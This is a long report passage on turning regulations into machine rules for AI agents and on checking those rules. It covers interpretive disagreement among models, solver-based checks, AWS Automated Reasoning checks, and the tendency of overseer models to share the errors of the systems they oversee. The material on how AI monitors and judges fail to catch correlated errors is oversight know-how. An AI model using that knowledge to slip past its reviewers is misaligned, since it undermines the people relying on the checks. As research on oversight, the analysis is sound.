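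The researchers tried two remedies from legal practice. They first told all five models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a principle narrowly, according to its text, or broadly, according to its purpose. This generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed principles, though how much it helped varied by principle.

Researchers had a model rewrite five principles until a judge model gave nearly the same verdicts under 12 interpretive approaches. One principle originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the new version required them not to "promote or condone" it. On a scale where 0 is full agreement and 1 is an even split, disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

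But the new principle is also less strict. A neutral summary of medieval torture methods would satisfy it but arguably violate the original. Most of the seven people who reviewed the rewritten principles saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. acknowledge that more consistent judgments do not necessarily match what a rule's writer intended.

### Newer models give steadier answers

Much of this instability seems to be gone in newer models. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a follow-up study by Petersen and others found that GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it used reasoning, but its answers still correlated poorly with people's.

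Posner and Saran's results, which a journal accepted in October 2026, are more striking. They gave GPT-5 a case that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car crash. Kansas law would limit the award to $250,000, and Nebraska law would not. The crash happened in one state, and the driver and passenger both lived in the other. Some judges had to decide which state's law applied under Wyoming's precise rule, and the rest under South Dakota's standard.

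| Decision-maker | Answers that matched the designated one |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-5 gave the designated answer in all 200 runs, and did so again when the researchers changed the prompt. That is plainly a success under Wyoming's rule. Under South Dakota's standard, Klerman and Spamann had designated the law of the state where both people lived, but Posner and Saran doubt that this was the only right answer. The official commentary on the standard describes that state as "likely" to have the most significant relationship, which leaves room for exceptions. One judge chose Kansas law because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there.

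GPT-5 never used the standard's flexibility. In effect, it treated the standard as a precise rule that the law of the shared home state always applies. The judges were also reluctant to limit the passenger's compensation, and applied the Kansas limit in 31% of cases when the designated answers required it in 46%. Posner and Saran think some judges may have made mistakes while others used the standard's flexibility to reach a result they thought was just.

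*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found a similar pattern in exam grading. Three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. The grading regulation did not specify how many marks an answer should lose for omitting the decisive citation. Two examiners agreed on one coherent reading, and the third took another. Of the 26 models, 22 gave grades in or near the range of the two examiners who agreed, and only one, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to the third examiner's grades. Someone who consulted only the models might have thought the regulation was clear.

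### Is one consistent reading good enough?

A defender of automated translation can fairly reply that people disagree too. Trained coders produced different programs from the same copyright law, and the federal judges matched the designated answer about as often as a coin toss would. Judges also don't always reveal what influenced them. In *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier study of a war-crimes appeal, Posner and Saran noted that sympathy for the defendant seemed to affect judges' decisions, but the judges avoided mentioning it. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, and the judges did so in 61% of theirs.

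Consistency is valuable because people in the same position get the same treatment and can plan around the rule. For some gaps, such as how to round a benefit payment, having a single answer may matter more than which answer it is.

But a model can interpret a rule the same way every time and still be wrong. GPT-4.1 scored 50% in the car-crash experiment because it always applied the law of the shared home state, even when the materials told it to use Wyoming's rule, under which that answer was always wrong. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) distinguishes whether a model gives the same answer each time from whether there is good reason to believe the answer. Models are becoming more consistent as they improve, and if their answers stop varying, it may become harder to notice when there is no good reason to believe them.

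Disagreement between judges is also useful because it shows that a text's meaning is disputed. When two courts read a law differently, a higher court can hear the arguments and choose a reading. If every company's translator read Article 10(3) the same way, the question of what it means might never reach a court.

Courts can change their minds as well. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld the state's limit on damages in a 2012 case, then ruled in 2019 that the limit violated the right to a jury trial. But models sometimes change their answers without a reason. When Lee and Egbert simply told ChatGPT that its answer about the trampoline was wrong, it modified the answer and then answered the original question differently.

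Consistency also doesn't require the translator to choose the reading. If people at the company choose a reading of Article 10(3), write down their reasons and have the policy engine apply that reading to every data set, the company gets the same consistency and a record that others can challenge. Whether the company is entitled to settle the question is a separate matter.

### Keeping several readings

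Several researchers therefore propose using models to find possible readings instead of choosing one. Waldon and colleagues recommend asking several models the same question in different ways, and treating the answers as arguments that a judge may have overlooked. In *Extraordinary Meaning*, Miller suggests generating many answers and sorting them into categories, which could reveal aspects of a question that nobody had considered. Van Leeuwen and colleagues call for formal methods that preserve uncertainty instead of giving a false impression of stability.

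There is some evidence that models can represent a range of views when asked. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about the word "vehicle". The spread of the simulated answers did not differ significantly from that of the real ones. The survey was several years old, so the model could have learned its results in training, a concern Kruse discusses. And knowing how many people would call something a vehicle doesn't settle whether a law banning vehicles from a park should apply to it.

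The company with the hiring tool could keep all three of its machine rules, each with the argument for it. The policy engine would run the first two before training, which would start only if both allowed the data. If both blocked the data, training wouldn't start. If the rules disagreed, as they do on data sets A and B, the engine would hold the run and send the case to a person, who would see the competing readings, decide, and record the reasons for later cases. The third rule would run once the company had a trained tool to test.

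Keeping several readings can also show how to avoid the dispute. If the company collected 30,000 applications, of which 1,200 came from people aged 60 or over, the data would satisfy both of the first two rules. But if one reading of a law requires a disclosure and another forbids it, no action satisfies both, and blocking the agent is no safer than letting it go ahead.

Human review suits decisions like this one, because a company starts few training runs. Reviewing the decisions of an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would be much harder. If the readings conflicted on 2% of requests, reviewers would face 200 cases a day and might start approving them out of habit. The organisation would do better to have someone settle common types of dispute in advance and reserve individual review for unusual or serious cases.

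The measure of disagreement from He and colleagues could help to decide which clauses need this treatment, but it can flag a clause only if the models disagree about it. Ten runs of ChatGPT missed one reading of the drink-driving article, and nearly all the models in the Thai study sided with the majority of the examiners. There is good reason to ask a lawyer when models disagree, but their agreement is only weak evidence that the text is clear. An easy precaution is to search the regulation for words such as "sufficiently", "reasonable" and "appropriate", and have a lawyer look at each one whether or not the models agree about it.

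## How translated rules are checked and kept up to date

Once a company has settled how to read a regulation, it still has to find out whether its machine rules match that reading. Many checks can help, but the most mathematical ones are easy to overrate. Suppose a law sets how long companies must keep customer records, and the translator gets the period wrong:

```
Law:     Delete a customer's record only after six years.
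Rule:    Allow deletion when a record is over six months old.
Action:  The agent deletes a record that is seven months old.
```

A logic solver is software that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. It can prove that the translated rule doesn't contradict itself and that the agent's action obeys it. Both proofs would be correct, but the deletion would still be illegal because the solver uses only the translation, not the law.

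The table lists the common checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What passing it establishes | Would it catch "six months"? |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | The code runs and uses fields that exist | No |
| Contradiction check | The rules can all hold at once | Only if another rule conflicts with this one |
| Test cases | The rules give the expected decision in the cases tested | Yes, if a test uses a record between six months and six years old |
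| Translation back into prose | The rule's meaning is clear to people who can't read code | Only if somebody compares the prose with the law |
| LLM judge | A model found no mismatch with the law | Probably, but it may miss subtler errors |
| Agreement among several models | The models read the law the same way | Yes, unless they all make the same mistake |
| Expert review | A person who knows the law accepts the rule | Yes, if the expert reads this rule closely |

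The ranking depends on how well people carry out each check. Testing the rules on twenty well-chosen cases can be more useful than having an expert skim hundreds of rules.

### What a solver can prove

Contradiction checks are useful because a missed exception often shows up as a contradiction. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues at AWS, first released in November 2025) gives an example. An airline's policy began by ruling out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Much further into the document, it allowed refunds in special cases, such as when the airline had refused to let the passenger board. The translator wrote both statements as unconditional rules, so a passenger whom the airline had turned away was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The solver reported the case as impossible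 and identified the two rules.

A solver can't determine which of two conflicting rules is wrong, and the conflict is easy to fix badly. In an example from AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, one rule makes full-time employees eligible for leave, and another makes anyone with six months' service or less ineligible. AWS suggests merging them into a single rule that full-time employees with more than six months' service are eligible. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the ban on leave for newer employees. The merged rule doesn't cover them at all, so if an answer promised them leave, the software would no longer report it as wrong.

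*interwhen* (2026), a system that checks a model's work while the model runs, uses a stronger kind of proof. A language model writes a formal specification of each policy rule, then writes the checking code and a proof that the code matches the specification. The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It rules out mismatches between the specification and the code, but the specification itself could be wrong. If the model mistakenly wrote "six months" in the specification, the proof would guarantee that the code enforces six months.

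### Turning rules back into prose

Many lawyers can't read formal logic, so some tools turn each translated rule back into English for them to compare with the source. AWS does this with fixed templates such as "if … then …" instead of a language model, because a model might describe the rule inaccurately. A model that recognises the regulation could easily describe what the regulation requires instead of what the translated rule does.

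Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that models explained access rules fluently but could not reason about them precisely enough. Their tool first calculates exactly which requests a policy allows. A model then simplifies the description of those requests, and the tool rejects the simpler version if it doesn't match the exact set closely enough. With these summaries, people reviewing changes to a policy got 93% right on the hardest part of the task, up from 39%.

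A round-trip check is fully automatic. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tried it on two Texas legal codes in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A model translates the law into logic, turns the logic back into prose, and translates that prose into logic again. A solver then tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. A mismatch means at least one step went wrong, and the researchers count equivalence as evidence of a faithful translation. Equivalence is fairly weak evidence against a plain misreading, though. If the model wrongly put "six months" in the first logical version, the error would carry through the prose into the second, and the two would match.

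### What LLM judges add

An LLM judge, unlike a solver, can compare a rule directly with the law, but its verdict isn't guaranteed to be correct. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) argues that a solver should always make the final check, because even strong learned judges accept too many wrong answers. This is a good argument for having a solver apply the rules, but it doesn't help establish that the rules are right, since a model still has to translate the legal text into logic.

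Judges can also catch a problem that logic misses. Suppose employees qualify for parental leave after 12 months, and a chatbot tells someone that employees with ten years' service qualify. This follows logically from the rule, but most people would take it to mean that they need ten years. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that language models are useful here because they tend to draw the same inferences as people.

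### How Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks work

AWS combines most of these methods in Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a written policy. It has been generally available since August 2025 and is separate from the policy engine that controls agents' use of tools.

A customer uploads a document, and software splits it into passages. A language model finds the statements in each passage that it can express formally and writes them as variables and logical rules. For example, "length of service in months" might be a variable, and a rule might make full-time employees with more than 12 months of service eligible for leave. If the logic is malformed, the model gets the error back and tries again. The software then combines the results from all the passages, merging variables with similar meanings and dropping duplicate rules.

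When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into the policy's variables. "I've worked here full-time for 18 months, so can I take leave?" becomes two facts, and the chatbot's "yes" becomes a claim. A solver compares the three translations, and the share that agree in meaning becomes the confidence score. By default, all three must agree. The solver then checks the claim against the rules:

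- **Valid** means that the claim follows from the facts and the rules.
- **Invalid** means that it contradicts them.
- **Satisfiable** means that it could be true or false, depending on facts that nobody has stated.
- **Impossible** means that the stated facts conflict with the rules, or that the rules conflict with each other.
- **Translation ambiguous** means that too few of the models agreed, so the service doesn't give a verdict on that claim.

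When a translation is ambiguous, the service shows two versions and a situation in which they lead to different results. For example, one model might have recorded "two years" as 24 months and another as 2. This is very helpful for debugging, but it doesn't test whether the law itself is ambiguous. An and colleagues describe translation by three models only for questions and answers. If the translator misread the policy document, all three models could agree on how to translate an answer, and the solver would still check it against the wrong rule.

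The solver is an advantage when rules interact. In one example, a park's prices depend on the season, a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax and prepaid credits. A senior asked whether $35.40 was enough to get in during the low season, and a chatbot answered no. The solver found that buying credits would lower the cost to about $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since surpassed, both accepted the chatbot's wrong answer when asked to judge it.

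According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service reports its findings but doesn't block anything, so the customer's application has to act on them. It also checks only what the policy's variables can represent. In AWS's example, a student says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If no variable records whether a note is fake, the service might mark the statement as valid.

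### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announces Automated Reasoning checks without defining the "up to 99%" figure that appears in its title. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes the figure as accuracy "at detecting correct responses from LLMs". A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, applies the figure only to unambiguous translations.

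An and colleagues, who report "soundness" above 99%, define the term most clearly, as 100% minus the percentage of all decisions that were wrong approvals. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, and the service made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, for a soundness of 99.4%. A system that never approved anything would score 100%, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure favors systems that withhold approval.

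The service approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 15%. The table compares the service with LLM judges on the same answers.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Incorrect answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
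| Three LLM judges agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

The service made far fewer wrong approvals than the judges, mostly because it approved far fewer answers. An answer it approved was only slightly less likely to be wrong than one approved by a single judge. AWS's *Prove it part 2* states that the tool "never asserts something it cannot prove". This may be true of the logic, but the ten wrong approvals show that a proof can be sound while the rules or the translated answer is wrong.

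An and colleagues reasonably reply that a refusal to approve is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise its answer using the solver's explanation or pass the question to a person. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. A person would still have to handle more than half, and which answers counted as valid was determined by the service's own checks.

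Expert review helped more. The benchmark used unreviewed rules, but in a separate case study, people spent several hours correcting the translated version of Ryanair's refund policy. They had to decide, for example, whether a passenger who took a flight that was five hours late could still get a refund. On 62 test answers, the number of incorrect answers approved fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. Only 18 of the answers were incorrect, and the reviewers had used some of the tests while making corrections, so the absence of wrong approvals doesn't show that they would be rare.

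Reviewing a regulation would take much longer. When the researchers translated a 274-page document, they got 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At two minutes a rule, an expert would need about 49 hours to read the rules once, not counting the time to consider how they interact.

### Revising rules until they pass the tests

In June 2026, AWS announced a feature that automates part of this work by identifying the changes a policy needs to pass the customer's tests (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). The customer approves each change before it takes effect.

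This works well if the tests are right, but if a test is wrong, the feature can turn a correct rule into an incorrect one. Suppose a policy grants leave after more than 12 months' service, and the machine rule matches it. Someone in human resources writes a test in which an employee with exactly 12 months should qualify. The test fails, and the obvious repair is to change "more than 12" in the rule to "12 or more", after which every test passes. The person who approves the change may well be the person who wrote the test, and would see nothing wrong with it.

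The customer must also supply one to five source documents, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyIterativeRefinementContent*, so the model has a chance to detect the conflict. Another precaution is to have someone else write a second set of tests from the regulation and to keep those tests out of the revision process. If the revised rules pass the first set and fail the second, either the revision or one of the tests is probably wrong.

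The other new feature rewrites the descriptions of variables so that fewer translations are ambiguous. A new description can settle a legal question without anyone noticing. AWS's troubleshooting guide recommends a detailed description in which "full-time" means working 40 or more hours a week. But if the original policy never defined "full-time", the 40-hour threshold is a new rule. US health-insurance law counts employees as full-time at 30 hours a week.

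### A generator and a verifier in a loop

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, use a second model instead of the customer's tests to drive the revisions. A generator model turns each provision of a law into code with three parts: when the provision applies, what counts as compliance, and how it affects other provisions. A verifier model scores the code from 0 to 5 on each of five criteria:

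- whether each new variable is necessary
- whether each condition is a concrete yes-or-no question
- whether the code follows the hierarchy of the law
- whether the logic is complete, including when facts are missing
- whether the code is valid

The generator then revises the code using the verifier's comments. This continues for up to ten rounds, and the system keeps the highest-scoring version.

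The researchers tested the code on cases under three laws. GPT-5 wrote the rules, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small and much older model, answered the factual questions about each case. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of real violations found with the share of reported violations that were real.

| Law | Code-as-Auditor | Next-best method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
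| EU AI Act | 90.7 | 87.6 | 3.1 |
| GDPR | 61.2 | 57.8 | 3.4 |
| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act | 55.3 | 43.0 | 12.3 |

These gains come from the whole system, which also includes a code template and a method for adapting questions to each case, so they don't measure the verifier's contribution alone. When the researchers removed the loop, the generated code was invalid and scored zero, so the loop clearly helps get the code to run.

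Its effect on legal accuracy is less reassuring, because scores rose until about ten rounds and then fell. By 14 rounds they had dropped by 12.7 points on the GDPR and 16.3 on the Korean law, more than the system's lead over the next-best method. Because the loop keeps the highest-scoring version, extra rounds should never lower the verifier's score. The verifier must therefore have given higher scores to code that did worse on the cases. The researchers also used these results to choose ten rounds, which may make the system look slightly better than it is.

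Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the loop does not certify that the code preserves the law's meaning. Their test is still a good model because its answers came from 406 published decisions by Korea's privacy regulator. An organisation that has such decisions can test its rules against the regulator's own interpretation. Many newer regulations, including much of the EU AI Act, have few such decisions so far.

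### The missing answer key

A test case needs a correct answer, and somebody has to interpret the law to supply it. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. If a person or model writes both the rule and the test from the same misreading of a clause, the incorrect rule will pass.

Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, partly avoid the problem with metamorphic testing, which compares related cases instead of checking each answer. It may be hard to work out exactly how much US income tax a blind person owes, but it is much easier to see that they shouldn't owe more than an otherwise identical sighted person. If the software calculates a higher tax for the blind person, it has a bug, even if nobody knows the right amount for either of them.

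Checking only that higher earners owe more tax misses some large errors, such as a program that taxes all income at one flat rate. The researchers therefore added tests that compare how fast the tax rises over different income ranges. In their example, a single person's tax rate goes from 12% to 22% at $40,525 of taxable income. Each extra dollar should add 12 cents of tax between $35,000 and $40,525, and an average of about 18 cents between $35,000 and $48,000. A flat-tax program would give the same figure for both ranges and fail the test.

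This test would miss a wrong threshold. If the program started the higher rate at $41,525, the second average would be about 17 cents, still more than 12, so the program would pass. Metamorphic tests are therefore good at finding rules with the wrong shape but poor at finding wrong numbers.

The comparisons are legal interpretations too, though usually less controversial ones. The study states the rule about blindness in two ways, first that the blind person owes no more than the other person, and second that the blind person owes less. The second version would fail correct software whenever both people had no income, because neither would owe anything. A language model wrote the study's comparisons from the tax documents, an approach explored earlier in *On the Potential and Limitations of Few-Shot In-Context Learning* (Srinivas, Das and colleagues, 2023). A misreading of the law could therefore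 get into the tests as well.

The method improved the programs. For each set-up, the researchers generated ten programs for the hardest task, tax on retirement payments, and gave the coding model every failed comparison so that it could fix them. The table shows the percentage of test cases that the worst of the ten programs passed.

| Model | No comparisons | Simple comparisons | Comparisons of rates |
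|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 86% | 93% |

Newer models have surpassed all three. To measure the improvement, the researchers still had to write a reference program by hand as an answer key for the 2021 tax year. They note that it may itself contain bugs.

The same approach could work for a guardrail. If a hospital's overseer blocks an agent that asks for a patient's diagnosis to book an appointment, it should also block a request for both the diagnosis and the address for the same purpose. A tester could spot an inconsistency between the two decisions without having to decide exactly which information is necessary for booking.

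### When the law or the model changes

A rule that passes every check can become wrong when the law changes. Amendments are fairly easy to spot because the text is different, but a court judgment can change what a rule should do without changing the statute's text, as when the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's limit on damages. Somebody therefore has to watch for judgments and official guidance as well as new legislation.

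When a regulation changes, an organisation needs a link from each rule to its source to find the rules affected. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the "fidelity report" that AWS generates when it translates a document links every rule and variable to numbered statements in the text. For a regulation, one link per rule often won't be enough. If legislators amend the definition of "consent", the change affects every rule that relies on consent, including those whose own source clause is unchanged.

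The organisation also needs to keep old versions of its translated rules. AWS lets customers save numbered versions that nobody can edit, and a guardrail can use one of these while staff work on a draft. The organisation has to log which version was applied to each request so that it can find out whom a faulty rule affected. If a new law applies only to future events, decisions about earlier events may still depend on the old version.

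Translating the whole regulation again after each amendment is risky, because the new translation may differ in places where the law hasn't changed. When Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues had GPT-4o write a program for an education tax credit ten times from a basic prompt, the best version passed 98% of the tests and the worst passed 18%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs passed 97% every time, so this variation isn't inevitable. Retranslating only the affected rules is usually safer. A solver can then search for cases that the old and new versions decide differently, and a lawyer can check that the amendment explains each difference.

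Saved tests need updating too. AWS customers can rerun their tests whenever they change a policy, which helps catch accidental errors. But after an amendment, some expected answers will still reflect the old law, and a correct new rule will fail those tests. If the customer then runs the automatic revision feature, it may propose changing the rule back.

Automated Reasoning checks use language models to translate every answer, so a change in one of those models could alter the results even when the version of the rules is fixed. Simpson and colleagues saw a large shift of this kind within weeks, although the model's name hadn't changed. An organisation should therefore rerun its tests on a schedule, as well as when the law or its own rules change.

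### One proposal for a shared record

In June 2026, *Constitutional AI Protocol* (Sato, 2026) proposed a standard format for keeping track of all this. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is one author's proposal, has no official standing and expires on 10 December 2026.

Sato's "Regulation Record" is an intermediate step between the law and the code. Each record names the law and article, summarises the requirement in plain language, and gives a version number and the date the requirement took effect. It must also list at least one event that should prompt a review. For Article 6 of the GDPR, the events are a ruling by the EU's highest court, new guidance from the European Data Protection Board and an amendment by the European Parliament. Software would convert the records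 into Cedar, and a registry would notify users of new versions. This would be a real improvement on storing rules without explanation.

The draft also shows how a tidy record can make a weak rule look authoritative. In the GDPR example, the suggested code blocks a request if it has no lawful basis or relies on consent that is absent. It would allow any request labelled "contract", whether or not a contract exists. The example names the European Data Protection Board as the record's certifier, but the signature is a placeholder. A real signature would show who approved the record, but not whether the record was correct.

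A more serious gap is that the draft has no category for updates that allow something previously blocked. A change that might block something previously allowed counts as major, and a person must review it. If new clauses leave everything previously allowed unaffected, the change counts as minor, and users can have the software accept it automatically. An update that wrongly allows something could easily pass as minor, although users are least likely to report this kind of error.

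## Shared errors between the overseer and the system it oversees

Many checks on a translated rule use a second language model to review the rule, write tests for it or judge the agent's behaviour. The protection this adds depends more on how often the second model errs on the clauses the first model got wrong than on its overall error rate.

### The chance that both models fail

Suppose a translator misreads a share *a* of a regulation's clauses, and a reviewer misreads a share *b*. The chance that both misread the same clause is:

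P = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here *r* is the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same clauses. The term *ab* is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest is the extra overlap from shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives the same formula for two models that judge the same claims.

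If the overseer and the system it oversees each misread 5% of clauses and their errors are independent, both will misread 0.25% of clauses, or 25 in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both will misread about 3.1% (0.25% + 0.6 × 5% × 95%), or 310 in 10,000.

| r | Clauses that both misread | Share of the translator's misreadings that the reviewer also misreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
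| 0.3 | 1.7% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If the reviewer's and translator's errors are correlated at r = 0.6, a reviewer that is right 95% of the time overall correctly reads only 38% of the clauses the translator gets wrong, rather than the 95% a company might expect. The correlation also reduces the benefit of better models. Halving both error rates would cut joint failures only to about half if r stayed at 0.6, compared with a quarter if the errors were independent.

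The formula counts every clause that both models misread, even if they misread it differently. A reviewer that misreads the clause differently may still object to the rule, and a person might then notice the problem. It is more dangerous when both models make the same mistake, so some of the studies below count only identical wrong answers.

### One misread exception in three roles

Several language models could learn the same misreading of a regulation. For example, HIPAA's "minimum necessary" limit has an exception for treatment, but the exception doesn't cover use of patient information by a hospital's own staff. Suppose many websites shorten the exception to "the limit does not apply to treatment", and three language models have learned that version.

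The translator leaves out the line of code that checks the type of activity. An LLM judge compares the code with the regulation, reads the exception as loosely as the translator did, and approves the code. Later, a doctor asks the agent to prepare for a patient's knee appointment. A more careful agent might have requested only the relevant records, but this one makes the same mistake and requests the complete chart. The policy engine applies the faulty rule and allows the request. If another model audits the log against that rule, it will find nothing wrong.

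If the translator, judge and agent each misread 5% of clauses independently, all three would misread the same clause about once in 8,000 clauses. If they shared all their errors, this would happen once in 20 clauses.

### Where shared errors come from

The models in this example learned from the same text. This is likely even when models come from different companies, because developers draw on much of the same public web. Models can also share a base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models and found that two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The two were from the same model family, and one could also process images.

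A buyer can't always tell which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Developers also train models on other models' output. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained larger models on answers from smaller ones and concluded that the larger models gained knowledge previously found only in the smaller ones. Mistakes could presumably spread in the same way.

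A faulty machine rule causes shared errors no matter how different the judge and agent models are. If both receive the machine rule instead of the regulation, neither can check the rule against the regulation. The judge in the HIPAA trial by Datla and colleagues was given the rule instead of the regulation, so using another company's model as the judge would not have helped to find a mistake in the rule.

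### From 27 students to 48 coding agents

Some shared errors occur because a problem is hard, and people make them too. Engineers have long tried to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if their results differed. This check fails if both programs make the same error at the same time.

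In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently of each other. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar readings show an incoming missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

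Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, but at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent errors would have produced only about 126 such tests, given how often each program failed. Roughly half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these angles.

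Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may remove unusual faults and leave the common ones, which reflect typical misconceptions. Repeated reviews by language models could have the same effect on translated rules. Each review would remove some errors, and the models would share a growing proportion of those left. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one problem, and that writing several versions of a program might still be worthwhile.

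*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Five agent systems, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, produced 48 working programs from the original specification. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, while independent errors would have led to 115 such tests.

Many of the programs contained the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages.

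Ron and colleagues also tested every group of three programs, with the majority deciding each result. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program; without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The groups that still failed averaged about 416 failures, almost the same as the 419 tests on which at least two programs in each language failed together, so voting seems to have removed the unusual errors but not the shared one.

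*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for 12 mostly weaker models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

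Changing the prompt made almost no difference to how much the errors overlapped. An organisation that asks the same model to translate a rule and then review it "as a sceptical lawyer" shouldn't count the review as a second opinion. The programs also shared more failures on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which correspond to the exceptions and thresholds in a regulation.

### How similar models' mistakes are

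In their main comparison, Kim and colleagues tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

Models agree on wrong answers partly because of the questions, where one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. This explanation offers little reassurance to someone who relies on an overseer, since a confusingly worded clause could mislead the overseer and the system it oversees in the same way.

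Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models using a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It deals with a problem in comparing accurate models, which is that they agree often simply because both are usually right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

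Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA score is about 0.42, where 0 is the score for independent errors and 1 is the score for complete agreement. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so a 51 to 49 split between two options doesn't count as a firm choice.

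A more capable overseer may therefore make fewer mistakes but have more of the remaining ones in common with the system it oversees. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

Later studies with newer models also found substantial correlations. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation (r) among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers LLMs that judge product data, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that process both images and text.

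| Study | r within a model family | r between families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |

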